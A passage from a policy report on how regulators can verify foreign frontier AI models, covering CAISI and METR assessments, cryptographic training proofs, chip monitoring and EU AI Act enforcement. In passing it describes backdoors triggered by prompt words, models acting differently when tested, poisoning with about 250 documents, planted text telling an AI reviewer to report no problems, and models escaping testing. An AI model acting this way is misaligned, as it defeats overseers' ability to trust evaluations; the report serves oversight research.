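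The developer's security is just as hard to judge from outside. Nobody needs to steal weights that anyone can download, but an intruder could tamper with a model before its release. CAISI's duties include looking for hidden backdoors, but its assessment of GLM-5.2 reports no test for them. Standard benchmarks would probably miss behaviour triggered by particular words in a prompt, like the insecure code CrowdStrike reported, and a model might recognise that it is being tested and behave differently.

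Finally, the tests don't show what updates the developer plans. The developer can change an online service overnight. A downloaded copy stays the same, but the developer may never repair it, and a hospital that depends on it has no contract requiring repairs.

### Governments testing a rival's models

CAISI has a conflict of interest when it tests foreign models, because it belongs to a department that promotes American business. When it published the DeepSeek evaluation in 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said it made clear that "American AI dominates" and that relying on foreign AI was "dangerous and shortsighted". CAISSI's current duties include assessing adversaries' systems and helping to ensure American dominance of international standards, according to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*.

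This conflict of interest is a good reason to check the results, and many of them can be checked because the model's weights are open. CAISI has published its main settings, and most of its benchmarks are public. A university in Brazil or Switzerland could download GLM-5.2 and repeat much of the work. Z.ai could also repeat it and point out any mistakes.

CAISI has also published findings unfavorable to American companies, which an agency that only wanted to promote American products could have left out. It reported that DeepSeek V4 Pro cost less than the closest American model on five of seven benchmarks, and that GLM-5.2 resisted hijacking better than other Chinese models.

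The private benchmarks are the weakest point, because nobody outside CAISI can check whether the tasks are fair. CAISI could let a neutral institute inspect them in confidence, or publish each benchmark after retiring it.

A government can also choose when to publish. According to Just Security, CAISI tested DeepSeek-R1 within a week of its release in January 2025, but the results stayed inside the Commerce Department for months because its leadership could not decide what to do. Outsiders can't tell whether a delay like this comes from indecision or from suppressing an awkward result. Committing to a publication date before the test begins would help prevent both.

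Testing with another country makes it harder for one government to skew the results. Just Security argues that joint assessments would also make it harder for Beijing to dismiss restrictions as protectionism. They would probably be more persuasive to other governments than to China, which has little reason to see Britain as neutral. Both partners can also miss the same mistake in a joint test.

Separate tests of the same model are better evidence. UK AISI and CAISI each tested GLM-5.2 with their own cyber tasks, and both found it comparable to Opus 4.6, though UK AISI rated it lower on long attacks. Japan's AI Safety Institute published an assessment of GLM-5.3 on 30 October and found that the model's ability to develop attack code was more than twice that of the previous model, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026).

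### What METR learned from Anthropic's files

For a regulator in London or Tokyo, Anthropic is a foreign developer too. It doesn't publish its weights, but it has shown outsiders much more of its safety process than Z.ai or Moonshot has. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) covers how it trains its models, how it monitors its staff's use of them, and models it has not released. The report is organised much like a safety case, with numbered claims, the evidence for each and a list of limitations.

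A product test is unlikely to reveal some of the safety failures that a developer can disclose. Anthropic uses filters to stop its models from helping anyone build a biological weapon. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the company disclosed that these filters did not run on about 133 million chats with its contractors over eleven months, until April 2026. A government tester with an ordinary customer account would have encountered the filters and had no reason to suspect that they were off for contractors.

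METR reviewed the section of Anthropic's Risk Report on misalignment, the risk that a model pursues aims its developer did not intend. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) call their review "relatively lightweight". They relied only on the internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or redacted any part of it, but made no redactions.

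The internal version contained examples that Anthropic withheld from the public. These examples led the reviewers to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. A host regulator that read only the public version would therefore have been too confident in the monitoring.

Jurkovic and colleagues still agreed, as their best guess, that the risk of catastrophe from misalignment was low in July, mainly because the models were not yet capable enough rather than because the safeguards or alignment training were good. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

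Inside access works best for questions that the developer can answer. An assessor with the right files from Anthropic can find out whether its filters were on and which incidents its monitors missed. The files can also show how hard the company has looked for harmful tendencies in a model, but they can't settle whether it has some that no test has revealed, because nobody at Anthropic knows that for certain.

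#### Deeper access and heavier redaction

METR has since gained deeper access. On 15 October, Anthropic announced that six METR staff could use its internal tools and systems almost as freely as its own risk assessors, and that it would have no veto over their risk analysis (春夏冬, 2026, *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず*). Anthropic kept the right to redact non-public information.

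In November, METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), on how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. Anthropic exercised its right to redact, removing most of the evidence that METR had found most informative because it could help other developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions and describe the important redactions. It also warned that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

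METR's conclusions sometimes differ from Anthropic's. In May, METR (2026) found that an earlier risk report did not adequately support its claim of very low risk from automated research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, agrees that catastrophic risk from the July models had been low, but says those models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. A regulator abroad can rely on these judgements as European states relied on RDW's, but it should ask Anthropic to show it the redacted evidence in confidence.

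The regulator should also be careful when it compares a developer that discloses its safety problems with one that doesn't. Anthropic's known faults now include weak monitoring and eleven months of missing filters, while nobody outside Moonshot knows whether that company has the same problems. A regulator that simply counted published faults would favour Moonshot, and other developers would learn to keep their safety records private.

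## Checking claims about training without seeing the code or data

METR learned about Anthropic's safety process because Anthropic let it read confidential files. A developer that refuses to show its files to a foreign government might still agree to prove a few facts about how it trained or tested a model, if it can keep the rest secret. Some ways of doing this are cheap and work today. Researchers have tried most of the others only on models far smaller than the ones regulators worry about.

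| Claim | Why a host regulator would want proof | Suitable methods |
|---|---|---|
| The model on sale is the one the regulator tested | The developer could replace it after approval | Fingerprints of the weights |
| The developer used no more than a stated amount of computing | Some laws impose extra duties above a threshold | Training records, monitoring of chips |
| The training data left out certain material | The data might contain the test questions | Training records, zero-knowledge proofs |
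| The model got a stated score on a stated test | The developer could invent the score | Zero-knowledge proofs, secure hardware |

### Fingerprints of model weights

A cryptographic hash function turns a file of any size into a short string, often 64 characters long. The same file always gives the same string, and changing a single bit of the file gives a different one. Nobody knows a practical way to make two files with the same string, so the string works as a fingerprint for the file.

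Before the regulator's test, the developer computes a fingerprint of the weights and gives it to the regulator. A hospital that later installs the model computes the fingerprint of its own copy and compares the two. This takes almost no effort, and the fingerprint doesn't reveal the weights. The fingerprint also commits the developer to one version, because they can't later produce different weights that match it.

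The method works less well for an online service, because the customer never has the file. The developer can give the regulator the right fingerprint and serve customers a different model. Harmless changes also cause mismatches. For example, the compressed version of GLM-5.2 that CAISI tested would have a different fingerprint from the full one. A fingerprint of the weights also doesn't cover the filters and standing instructions around the model.

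A matching fingerprint shows that two copies are the same, but not how the developer made them. Huawei's inspectors could rebuild a program from its source code to compare it with the installed version. Rebuilding a frontier model from its training data would cost as much as training it, so verifiers look for ways to repeat only part of the work.

### Training records and spot checks

In 2023 the researcher Yonadav Shavit proposed that AI chips should occasionally record fingerprints of the weights they are training, and that developers should keep records that explain how each set of weights came about. A check on such records has four steps:

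1. Before training, the developer gives the verifier fingerprints of the starting weights, the data and the training program.
2. During training, the developer saves the weights at regular intervals and hands over a fingerprint of each snapshot.
3. After training, the verifier picks some of the segments between snapshots at random.
4. The verifier re-runs each chosen segment from its first snapshot and checks that the result matches the next one.

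The developer must hand over the fingerprints before it learns which segments the verifier will pick. Otherwise, it could falsify the rest.

#### How many segments to check

Suppose the developer has divided a training run into 10,000 segments and falsified 1% of them. A random check misses the false segments 99% of the time, so the chance that n checks all miss them is about 0.99ⁿ. The verifier wants that chance to be 5%:

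0.99ⁿ = 0.05, so n = ln(0.05) / ln(0.99) ≈ 299

This is the rule of three again. The exact number of segments is slightly lower, at 294, because the verifier never checks the same one twice. The verifier therefore has to repeat just under 3% of the training.

| False segments out of 10,000 | Checks for a 95% chance of finding one |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 29 |
| 100 | 294 |
| 10 | About 2,590 |
| 1 | 9,500 |

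The number of checks needed depends on the share of false segments and hardly at all on the length of the run. If 1% of a million segments were false, 299 checks would still be enough, so the share of segments that must be checked falls as training runs get longer. If a check recognises a false segment only 80% of the time, the number needed rises from 294 to about 370.

Spot checks are poor at catching small changes. Souly and colleagues found in 2025 that about 250 malicious documents could plant a hidden response in a language model, and that this number did not rise noticeably with model size. A developer that fit those documents into one segment would probably go undetected under any practical number of checks.

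#### The largest test so far

*Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) tested a system of this kind on language models with up to 2 billion parameters. Saving and fingerprinting all the weights after every update would be slow, so the system multiplies the weights by a fixed matrix to get a much smaller set of numbers and fingerprints those instead. A developer who wanted to tamper with the weights without changing these numbers would have to alter many weights at once, which makes the cheating easier to catch. The system also fingerprints the data used in each update and replays about 1% of the updates.

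The system made training take at most 19% longer and caught nearly all attempts to add, remove or swap enough training text to poison a model. But Liu and Sharma spread the altered text evenly through the run, which makes it easier to find than text concentrated in one place.

A foreign regulator would also have trouble meeting the system's conditions. The verifier needs the starting weights and at least the final model. It also needs the training data to fully check that data was left out. The fast version runs a disguised program on the developer's computers to sign the records, and Liu and Sharma assume that the developer can't forge its output. That assumption may be reasonable for a university lab competing for a place on a leaderboard, but a company with a billion-dollar product and government backing would try much harder to forge the records.

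Even an honest replay of a segment may not match the original exactly, because chips working in parallel may add the same numbers in a different order each time, which changes the rounding errors. *OVIG* (2026), another spot-checking method, measures the normal variation by experiment and allows for it. A wider allowance reduces false accusations but makes it easier for a developer to hide small changes.

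Replaying segments of training also requires somebody to see the weights and data for those segments. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) proposes replaying small blocks of a fine-tuning run inside secure hardware, so that the verifier learns only whether each block passed.

### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof shows that somebody did a calculation correctly without revealing its secret inputs. The developer's software turns the calculation into a set of equations that all hold only if every step is right. The verifier checks a combination of these equations at random points, where an incorrect calculation would almost certainly fail. The proof masks the values so that the verifier learns nothing about them beyond the fact that the calculation is correct.

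Liang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *zkLLMPoT*, apply this to a secret model's test score:

1. The regulator chooses how to score the model and what score counts as a pass.
2. The developer commits to its weights with a kind of fingerprint.
3. Only then does the regulator choose the test texts.
4. The developer runs the model on them and returns the score with a proof.
5. The regulator checks the proof, which takes less than half a second.

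The order stops the developer from training on the test texts. The regulator learns the score but doesn't see the weights or the training data.

Liang and colleagues estimate that one graphics chip takes 131 seconds to generate the proof for a model with 13 billion parameters and a text of 512 tokens, or a few hundred words. They timed the parts of the calculation separately on made-up numbers and added up the results. A thousand such texts would take about 36 hours. The initial commitment takes about two minutes per billion parameters, so a model with a trillion would need roughly a day and a half. A developer could manage these computing times, especially with more chips.

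The test measures only the probability the model assigns to a given piece of text. This can indicate whether the model tends to refuse a dangerous request, but an hours-long cyberattack by an agent would involve far more text and many outside tools. The proof covers a copy of the model that uses simplified arithmetic, so the regulator needs separate evidence that the model on sale behaves the same way.

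#### Proving the training itself

Proving how a developer trained a model is much harder. Liang and colleagues report that an earlier system, Kaizen, needs about 15 minutes to prove one training step for a network with 10 million parameters. At that speed, proving a million steps would take about 28 years.

Fine-tuning is easier to verify than full training, because the developer can leave the large model unchanged and train a small add-on. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) describes proofs that show, without revealing the examples, that a developer used only approved data and didn't skip or reorder any updates. *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025) points out that many training proofs expose the training method, which is often a trade secret.

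In *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang propose a way around both problems. The developer would commit in advance to a private description of its method, and the auditor's devices would record fingerprints of the traffic between computers during training. The developer would then have to prove only randomly chosen calculations. They estimate that this would add about 2–10% to the cost of training, compared with an earlier estimate that proving a whole run would multiply the cost by about 500,000.

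Nobody has built this system. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimated in June 2026 that a working prototype would take about 36 months, and they list 13 unsolved problems. The design doesn't yet cover reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its answers or actions. It also doesn't cover models that use only a small part of their parameters for each word, such as Moonshot's Kimi K2. These are large gaps for a regulator because developers now use both widely.

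### Running a secret test on a secret model

Testing a closed model normally reveals either the regulator's questions to the developer or the developer's weights to the regulator, but secure hardware could keep both private. Some chips can set aside a protected area, called a trusted execution environment, that even the computer's owner is not supposed to be able to read.

Both sides first inspect the test program. The chip then loads it and produces a signed statement identifying the program that is running. After both sides check the signature, the developer sends the encrypted weights and the regulator sends the encrypted questions. The program runs the test and releases only what the two sides agreed on, such as a total score. This method runs the model at close to its normal speed, unlike a zero-knowledge proof.

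Lawfare, a legal and security publication, reports that Anthropic, UK AISI and OpenMined, an American non-profit, have demonstrated the use of code that both sides can inspect. It argues that such code has an advantage over human inspectors because people can't help remembering what they see.

CAISI signed a research agreement with OpenMined on 27 March 2026. According to NIST's *CAISI signs CRADA with OpenMined to Enable Secure AI Evaluations* (2026), they will use OpenMined's PySyft software to study ways to test AI systems when the model, the data or the test questions must stay confidential. The results will inform voluntary standards. The agreement doesn't oblige any developer to take part, but it could give regulators a common method to ask for.

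The chip is the main weak point. Its manufacturer holds the keys behind the signature, and researchers keep finding ways to extract secrets from the chip's protected areas. In *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Cankaya doubts that rival states would trust commercial suppliers to resist foreign governments, or even their own. A Chinese developer would have good reason to hesitate before putting its weights on an American chip at the US government's request. Britain would have less of a problem testing an American model.

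Restricting the output also limits what the regulator can learn. A score doesn't show why a model failed, and UK AISI learned a lot about Mythos 5 by reading its reasoning. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) suggests putting an AI system inside the protected area to read sensitive material and report only a non-sensitive conclusion. It estimates that this would take one to four years and warns that the AI reader would have to resist manipulation, since a developer could plant text in its files telling the reader to report no problems.

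### Monitoring chips and data centres

All these methods start from something the developer has declared. To find training that it hasn't declared, somebody has to watch the computers.

Cankaya's draft describes how rival governments might check each other's claims about training. Simple devices on the network cables would copy the traffic between a data centre's computers and send fingerprints of it to the verifier, while the developer kept the traffic itself. The verifier would later choose random samples, and the developer would have to feed the matching records into an isolated room of computers, which would repeat the work and report whether it broke the agreed rules. Guards and cameras would protect the equipment, which would attach to existing AI chips. Cankaya wants the system to cost less than 10% as much as the hardware it monitors, and ideally less than 1%.

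To cheat in secret, a developer has to avoid detection every time, which helps the verifier. However, a mismatch might come from a faulty cable as easily as from a hidden training run, so Cankaya wants both sides to agree beforehand on how to investigate mismatches.

A less intrusive system would show only that a data centre is not training a frontier model. *Verifiable constraints on frontier training via proofs of compartmentalization* proposes checking whether the data centre's work divides into separate compartments, on the grounds that answering customers' questions naturally divides this way and frontier training can't.

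The simplest approach is to audit the company's own records of what its chips did. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, say that basic logs would not be reliable enough to verify a slowdown, but that extra measures could reduce the error to about 6%. Even that error may be too large. If a company's chips perform 10²⁸ operations in a year, 6% is 6 × 10²⁶, more than enough to train many frontier models.

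Monitoring can't detect chips in a building that the verifier doesn't know about. A medical or vehicle regulator also can't put monitoring devices on a foreign company's cables without the home government's help.

### The distance from frontier scale

Meta's Llama 3.1, an open-weight model from 2024, has 405 billion parameters, and Kimi K2 has about a trillion. The table compares the largest demonstrations with models of these sizes. The VeriLoRA figures come from Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues.

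| Work | What it checks | Largest model | What separates it from a frontier model |
|---|---|---|---|
| VeriLoRA (2025) | One step of fine-tuning | 13 billion parameters | At about 250 seconds a step, 10,000 steps would take 29 days to prove |
| Liu and Sharma (2026) | Each update in a training run | 2 billion parameters | About 500 times fewer parameters than Kimi K2 |
| Liang and colleagues (2026) | A score on chosen texts | 13 billion parameters | Short texts, with the parts timed separately |
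| Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues (2026) | A whole pretraining run | None | A design without a working prototype |

The gap in computation between Liu and Sharma's timing runs and a frontier training run is larger than the difference in parameter counts. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter for each token of text. Liu and Sharma timed their system over 100 million tokens, so their largest timing run needed about 10¹⁸ operations. A frontier run can need tens of millions of times as many, spread over thousands of chips. Some of these chips will fail during training, and the records have to survive those failures.

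### Why a true proof may not establish safety

A developer can prove that its training data contained no instructions for making a nerve agent, but the model may still work them out from chemistry textbooks. The developer can also prove that the model scores high on a test of refusing openly malicious requests. GLM-5.2 would probably do well on such a test, yet it refused none of CAISI's ten exploit-building tasks. Liang and colleagues warn that their proof does not guarantee a model's safety more broadly.

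A proof can also cover only part of the training. A developer could prove every step from the starting weights to the finished model but have produced those starting weights in an earlier, undeclared run. The regulator can guard against this by requiring random starting weights generated from a number it supplies. It also needs to compare the fingerprints of the last recorded weights and the finished model, in case the developer continued training after the last recorded step.

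Complete training records can help against the kind of backdoor that Goldwasser and colleagues described, which product tests can't find. A verified record would show whether the declared training produced the weights and, if it did, would rule out later tampering. The developer could still have planted a backdoor through the training data, so someone trustworthy would have to examine the data too.

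#### Anthropic's training compute

Lawmakers use training compute as a rough guide to how dangerous a model might be. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, and California's law on frontier models uses 10²⁶. Authorities depend on developers to report the figure.

Outsiders can estimate the compute used to train a model if they know how many parameters it has and how many tokens it was trained on. Training takes about six operations per parameter per token. Meta trained the 405-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 on about 15.6 trillion tokens, for example, which gives about 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations. A regulator can count the parameters of an open-weight model but has to ask the developer for the number of tokens, and it usually knows neither figure for a closed model.

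In December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, said that public estimates of the computing used to train its models had typically been too high. He said that most of the Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, had used fewer than 10²⁶ operations (Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*). The researcher Ryan Greenblatt had earlier put Claude Mythos at around 10²⁷, based on how much computing Anthropic had, according to *Over eight months of progress in two*. His estimate may still be right, because Kaplan's statement doesn't cover every model.

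A developer could prove that a model was trained with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, and the model could still be among the most capable in the world. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said that relying on that threshold alone had left the Hugging Face incident outside regulation, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). Anthropic has proposed lowering the threshold to 10²⁵ and expects the change to affect Anthropic more than most of its competitors.

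A lower threshold would catch more models, but developers will keep finding ways to get more capability from each training operation. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies* points out that training a model to reason can improve it far more per operation than pretraining does, so a single total of operations can understate what the model can do. A regulator should test a model sooner if its total is high, but should never skip the test because the total is low.

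#### The Kimi K3 allegation

The total also leaves out computing that someone else paid for. In distillation, a developer trains a model on the outputs of another, usually stronger one, so the new model benefits from computing that its own total doesn't include.

On 22 July 2026, Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science adviser, accused Moonshot of large-scale, covert distillation of Anthropic's Fable 5 to build Kimi K3 (Chow, 2026, *Trump tech official accuses China’s Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic*). Randy Xian, a Moonshot employee, replied on X that Fable 5 had become public only about two weeks before Kimi K3 launched, and joked that training a new frontier model in 15 days would be a world record. *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) quotes researchers who said that the accusation lacked evidence and that nobody holds copyright in a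 model's output. China also rejected the accusation, saying its AI industry had progressed independently (The News International, 2026, *Why China is rejecting US claims that Moonshot AI stole Anthropic technology*).

Xian's point makes it very unlikely that Moonshot built Kimi K3 mainly from Fable 5's public service. The service could still have played a smaller role, because a developer can fine-tune a nearly finished model in days. Kratsios has the burden of proof, and the public evidence doesn't meet it.

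For a host regulator, the commercial dispute matters less than whether Moonshot has described its training accurately. In principle, the two companies could check this without showing each other their files. Private set intersection lets two parties find the items that appear in both their lists while revealing nothing else. Anthropic could enter fingerprints of Fable 5's answers to suspicious accounts, and Moonshot fingerprints of its training texts.

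A match would be strong evidence if the text was too distinctive to have come from anywhere else. No match would prove much less, because Moonshot could have reworded the answers, and even a small change gives a different fingerprint. Moonshot could also leave the disputed texts off its list. To rule that out, it would have needed to hand over fingerprints of all its data before training and let somebody check that training used nothing else.

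## Arranging evaluations of frontier models between countries

When a small country's regulator asks a developer how it trained a model, the developer can often ignore the request because it would lose few customers by staying out of that market. Several governments acting together would be harder to ignore, and they could share the cost of testing. The table compares the existing arrangements with the main proposals.

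| Arrangement | Who tests | What they can see | Who decides what follows | What happens on refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| International testing network (exists) | Members' AI institutes | Open weights, and whatever developers volunteer | Each member for itself | Nothing |
| EU AI Act (exists) | The EU's AI Office or experts it appoints | Whatever the European Commission demands, including weights | The Commission | Fines, or removal from the EU market |
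| US-China dialogue and alert channel (being set up) | Neither side tests the other's models | What the other government chooses to report | Each government for itself | Nothing |
| Certification of whole countries (proposed) | National regulators, which an international body audits | The regulator's work | The international body, then its members | Other countries restrict trade |
| Recognition of evaluations (proposed) | Accredited evaluators in the developer's country | Whatever that country's law provides | The host regulator accepts the result | The host regulator does its own tests |
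| Standing joint tests (proposed) | Allied institutes together | Open weights, and whatever developers volunteer | Each ally for itself | The allies test what they can and may restrict the product |
| International inspectorate (proposed) | International inspectors | The data centres and records that a treaty covers | The treaty's governing body | Members may impose sanctions |

### The international testing network

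The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science connects the government bodies that test AI models. Its ten members are Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States, according to the UK AI Security Institute (2026). China is not a member. The network began in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. Digital Watch's *Global network strengthens AI measurement and evaluation* reports that the network changed its name around the time of a December 2025 meeting in San Diego, and that Britain became its coordinator.

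Members have run three joint exercises. In the first, in November 2024, they tested Meta's Llama 3.1 on its academic knowledge, whether it invented answers, and how well it worked in several languages.

In the second test, in February 2025, they translated more than 6,000 prompts to see whether two open-weight models followed safety rules in ten languages, including Kiswahili, Farsi and Telugu. *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025), from Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources, reports that Singapore, Japan and Britain led the work. Human reviewers and an AI judge both marked the answers. The strength of the safeguards varied with the language and the type of harm, and the AI judge was more reliable in some languages than in others. A Kenyan regulator therefore can't assume that a model that refuses a dangerous request in English will also refuse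 it in Kiswahili.

The third exercise, published in July 2025, tested AI agents for leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cyberattacks. The EU's AI Office was one of three members that ran the cyber tests, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025). The participants mainly wanted to learn how to run such tests, so a developer could not cite the results as a pass. The United States, where many of the strongest models come from, is not on the published lists of participants in the second and third exercises.

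The network can help regulators interpret each other's results, but it cannot certify a model, demand access to one or keep one off a market. If institutes agreed to publish the same details about tools, budgets and prompts, a regulator elsewhere could understand differences like the one between GLM-5.2's two official ExploitBench scores.

The American and British institutes tested OpenAI's o1 together before its release in 2024, with the company's consent, and tested Kimi K3 in July 2026. The tests produced evidence about those two models, but neither institute could have forced an unwilling developer to take part.

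### The EU AI Act and foreign developers

The EU is the only network member in the table with a legal right to demand a foreign developer's model. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows that the EU's AI Act applies to anyone who places a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever they are based. The developer documents its own compliance, and the Commission checks after the model goes on sale rather than approving it beforehand, so the system is closer to self-certification than to type approval.

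#### The local representative

A developer from outside the EU must appoint a representative in the EU before offering a model there, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 54 Authorised Representatives of Providers of General-Purpose AI Models*. The representative keeps a copy of the technical documentation for ten years and gives the AI Office information on request. If the developer breaks the rules, the representative must end the arrangement and tell the AI Office why, but the representative may know only what the developer has sent.

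The documentation must describe how the developer trained and tested the model. Developers of models with systemic risk must also evaluate them, reduce their risks, report serious incidents and protect them against theft. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu, developers of free, open-source models do not need a representative unless the model poses systemic risk. A small Chinese open-weight model would normally be exempt, but one as capable as Kimi K3 probably would not.

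#### From questions to a ban

The Commission's powers over these developers took effect on 2 August 2026. It can use them in stages:

1. The AI Office talks to the developer. The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* calls these talks "a first tool of choice".
2. Under *Article 91* of the Act, as the European Commission publishes it, the Commission can request documents and any other information it needs to assess compliance. The request must set a deadline and warn of fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers.
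3. Under *Article 92*, the AI Office can evaluate the model if the answers are insufficient, or if it needs to investigate a systemic risk.
4. Under *Article 93*, the Commission can ask the developer to reduce a risk, restrict the model, withdraw it or recall it. It can also make a developer's promises binding.

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (European Commission, 2026) sets out what access the Commission can demand. This includes source code, weights and the computers that host the model, and can extend to everything the developer's own employees can see. When a closed model is tested on the developer's own computers, the developer could keep a copy of the test questions, so the Commission can also make it switch off logging.

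The Commission may appoint outside experts, but it must consider whether they have had contracts with any developer in at least the previous 12 months. This requirement protects independence but could exclude some of the most experienced people, since evaluators often learn their trade by working with developers.

In urgent cases, the European Commission can keep a model off the market before it opens formal proceedings, if there is a risk of serious damage and initial evidence that the developer has broken the Act. A Californian company could still refuse to hand over its weights, but it would then risk losing its European business.

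Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). A company with a turnover of €40 billion, a quarter of it from the EU, could be fined up to €1.2 billion, but would lose €10 billion in sales every year if it left the EU. A developer with a turnover below €500 million faces a fine of at most €15 million for a breach. If it gives its weights away and sells little in Europe, exclusion from the market would hardly hurt it.

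#### Use of the powers since August

The AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Global Relay's *EU requests leading AI companies to detail security and copyright practices* reports that the requests went to more than 30 developers.

The AI Office then questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about their summer incidents, including the attack on Hugging Face. It had found the companies' voluntary documents insufficient, according to Euronews reporting relayed in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026). In November the Commission asked for more information, including how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed. It also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder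 to monitor, according to Uuk's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (2026).

*'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers these incidents. The Act regulates models that developers place on the EU market, but these models escaped from testing. A company could argue that the Act doesn't cover unreleased models, and the Commission could answer that it expects developers to manage systemic risk throughout a model's life, including before release. If the company's argument succeeded, the AI Office would have much less power over internal models, which outside testers already find hardest to access.

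All the reported actions so far are requests for information. In an open letter described by Uuk, three civil society groups and several researchers point out that the strictest duties depend on what developers say about themselves. They want the EU to be able to check claims about training compute and test results, which would take more specialists. According to the headline of Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*, 40 of the office's 140 staff work on AI safety, and they have more than 30 developers to cover.

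### Proposals for stronger arrangements

#### Certifying whole countries

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes an International AI Organization that would certify countries instead of companies. Its members would agree on minimum standards, and each country would write them into law and supervise its own developers. The organisation would audit each country's regulator. Certified countries could ban imports of goods whose supply chains contain AI from uncertified countries, and stop exporting specialised chips to those countries. Trager and colleagues suggest making these bans a condition of certification, so that a country could not keep its certificate while trading freely with an uncertified one.

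GovAI's *Proposing an International Governance Regime for Civilian AI* cites aviation as one model for such a regime. In 2015, auditors from ICAO, the UN aviation body, examined Thailand's aviation regulator and found serious faults in how it supervised airlines. Other governments then imposed penalties. Japan and South Korea blocked new Thai charter flights, and that December the United States downgraded Thailand's safety rating, which stopped Thai airlines from opening American routes. The United States did not restore the rating until 2025.

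Uncertified AI in a supply chain is harder to identify than a plane from an uncertified country. A German pump might contain code that a subcontractor wrote with an uncertified model, and neither the manufacturer nor customs would know. The import ban would be easier to enforce if it covered only AI services and products that run a model.

#### Recognising each other's evaluations

Countries could also accept each other's test results. *Aiming for AI Interoperability* (2026) proposes extending two existing accreditation networks, IAF and ILAC, to AI. In such a network, a national body checks that a laboratory is competent and the other members accept that check, so a report on a toaster from a laboratory in Seoul can be accepted in Madrid.

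AI evaluators have not yet settled on how to test agents the way laboratories have for products such as toasters. Until they do, countries would do better to accept foreign scores as evidence and make their own decisions. A country that fully recognised foreign approvals, as vehicle authorities do under the 1958 Agreement, would be bound by a judgement that another competent tester might not reach.

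#### Standing joint tests

Just Security proposes that America's close partners turn occasional joint tests into a permanent programme. It also proposes including India, Israel, the Netherlands, Poland and Taiwan, which are outside the network. It estimates that a robust American testing centre, including regular tests of Chinese models, would cost $60 million a year.

NIST would use the results in its voluntary standards. Companies and government buyers could write those standards into their contracts, as the US defence department did with NIST's guidance on protecting sensitive information. A Chinese model that failed might lose customers without any government banning it. This route would be quicker than a treaty, but it depends on buyers caring about the result.

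#### An inspectorate

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that countries do not divert nuclear material to weapons. A country declares its material, and inspectors measure it, seal containers and install cameras. After the discovery of Iraq's secret weapons programme in 1991, the IAEA drew up an agreement that gives inspectors wider access to undeclared sites. The IAEA cannot punish a country, but it can report one to the UN Security Council.

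An AI inspectorate could have countries declare their large data centres and training runs, then check the declarations with monitoring devices or cryptographic records. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) proposes a treaty that would require audits of models, security and company governance once training compute passes a threshold. A network of national AI institutes would oversee the audits and could pause development if the risk was unacceptable, a power the existing network does not have.

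Nuclear inspectors can plan around physical quantities. The IAEA treats 8 kg of plutonium as roughly the amount from which a country could make a bomb. A training-compute threshold for AI models goes out of date much faster, and a thief can copy a finished model's weights and leave the original in place, so an inspector would find nothing missing.

The nuclear system is also strictest with countries that have no nuclear weapons. The five recognised nuclear powers accept inspections voluntarily and exclude their military programmes. An AI inspectorate would have to start with the United States and China, which have the most to hide. The EU AI Act excludes systems sold only for military or national security purposes, and *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) finds similar exclusions in many of the jurisdictions it covers. A treaty with the same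 exclusion would let a government exempt a training run from inspection by calling it military.

### How the proposals handle difficult cases

#### A country that refuses

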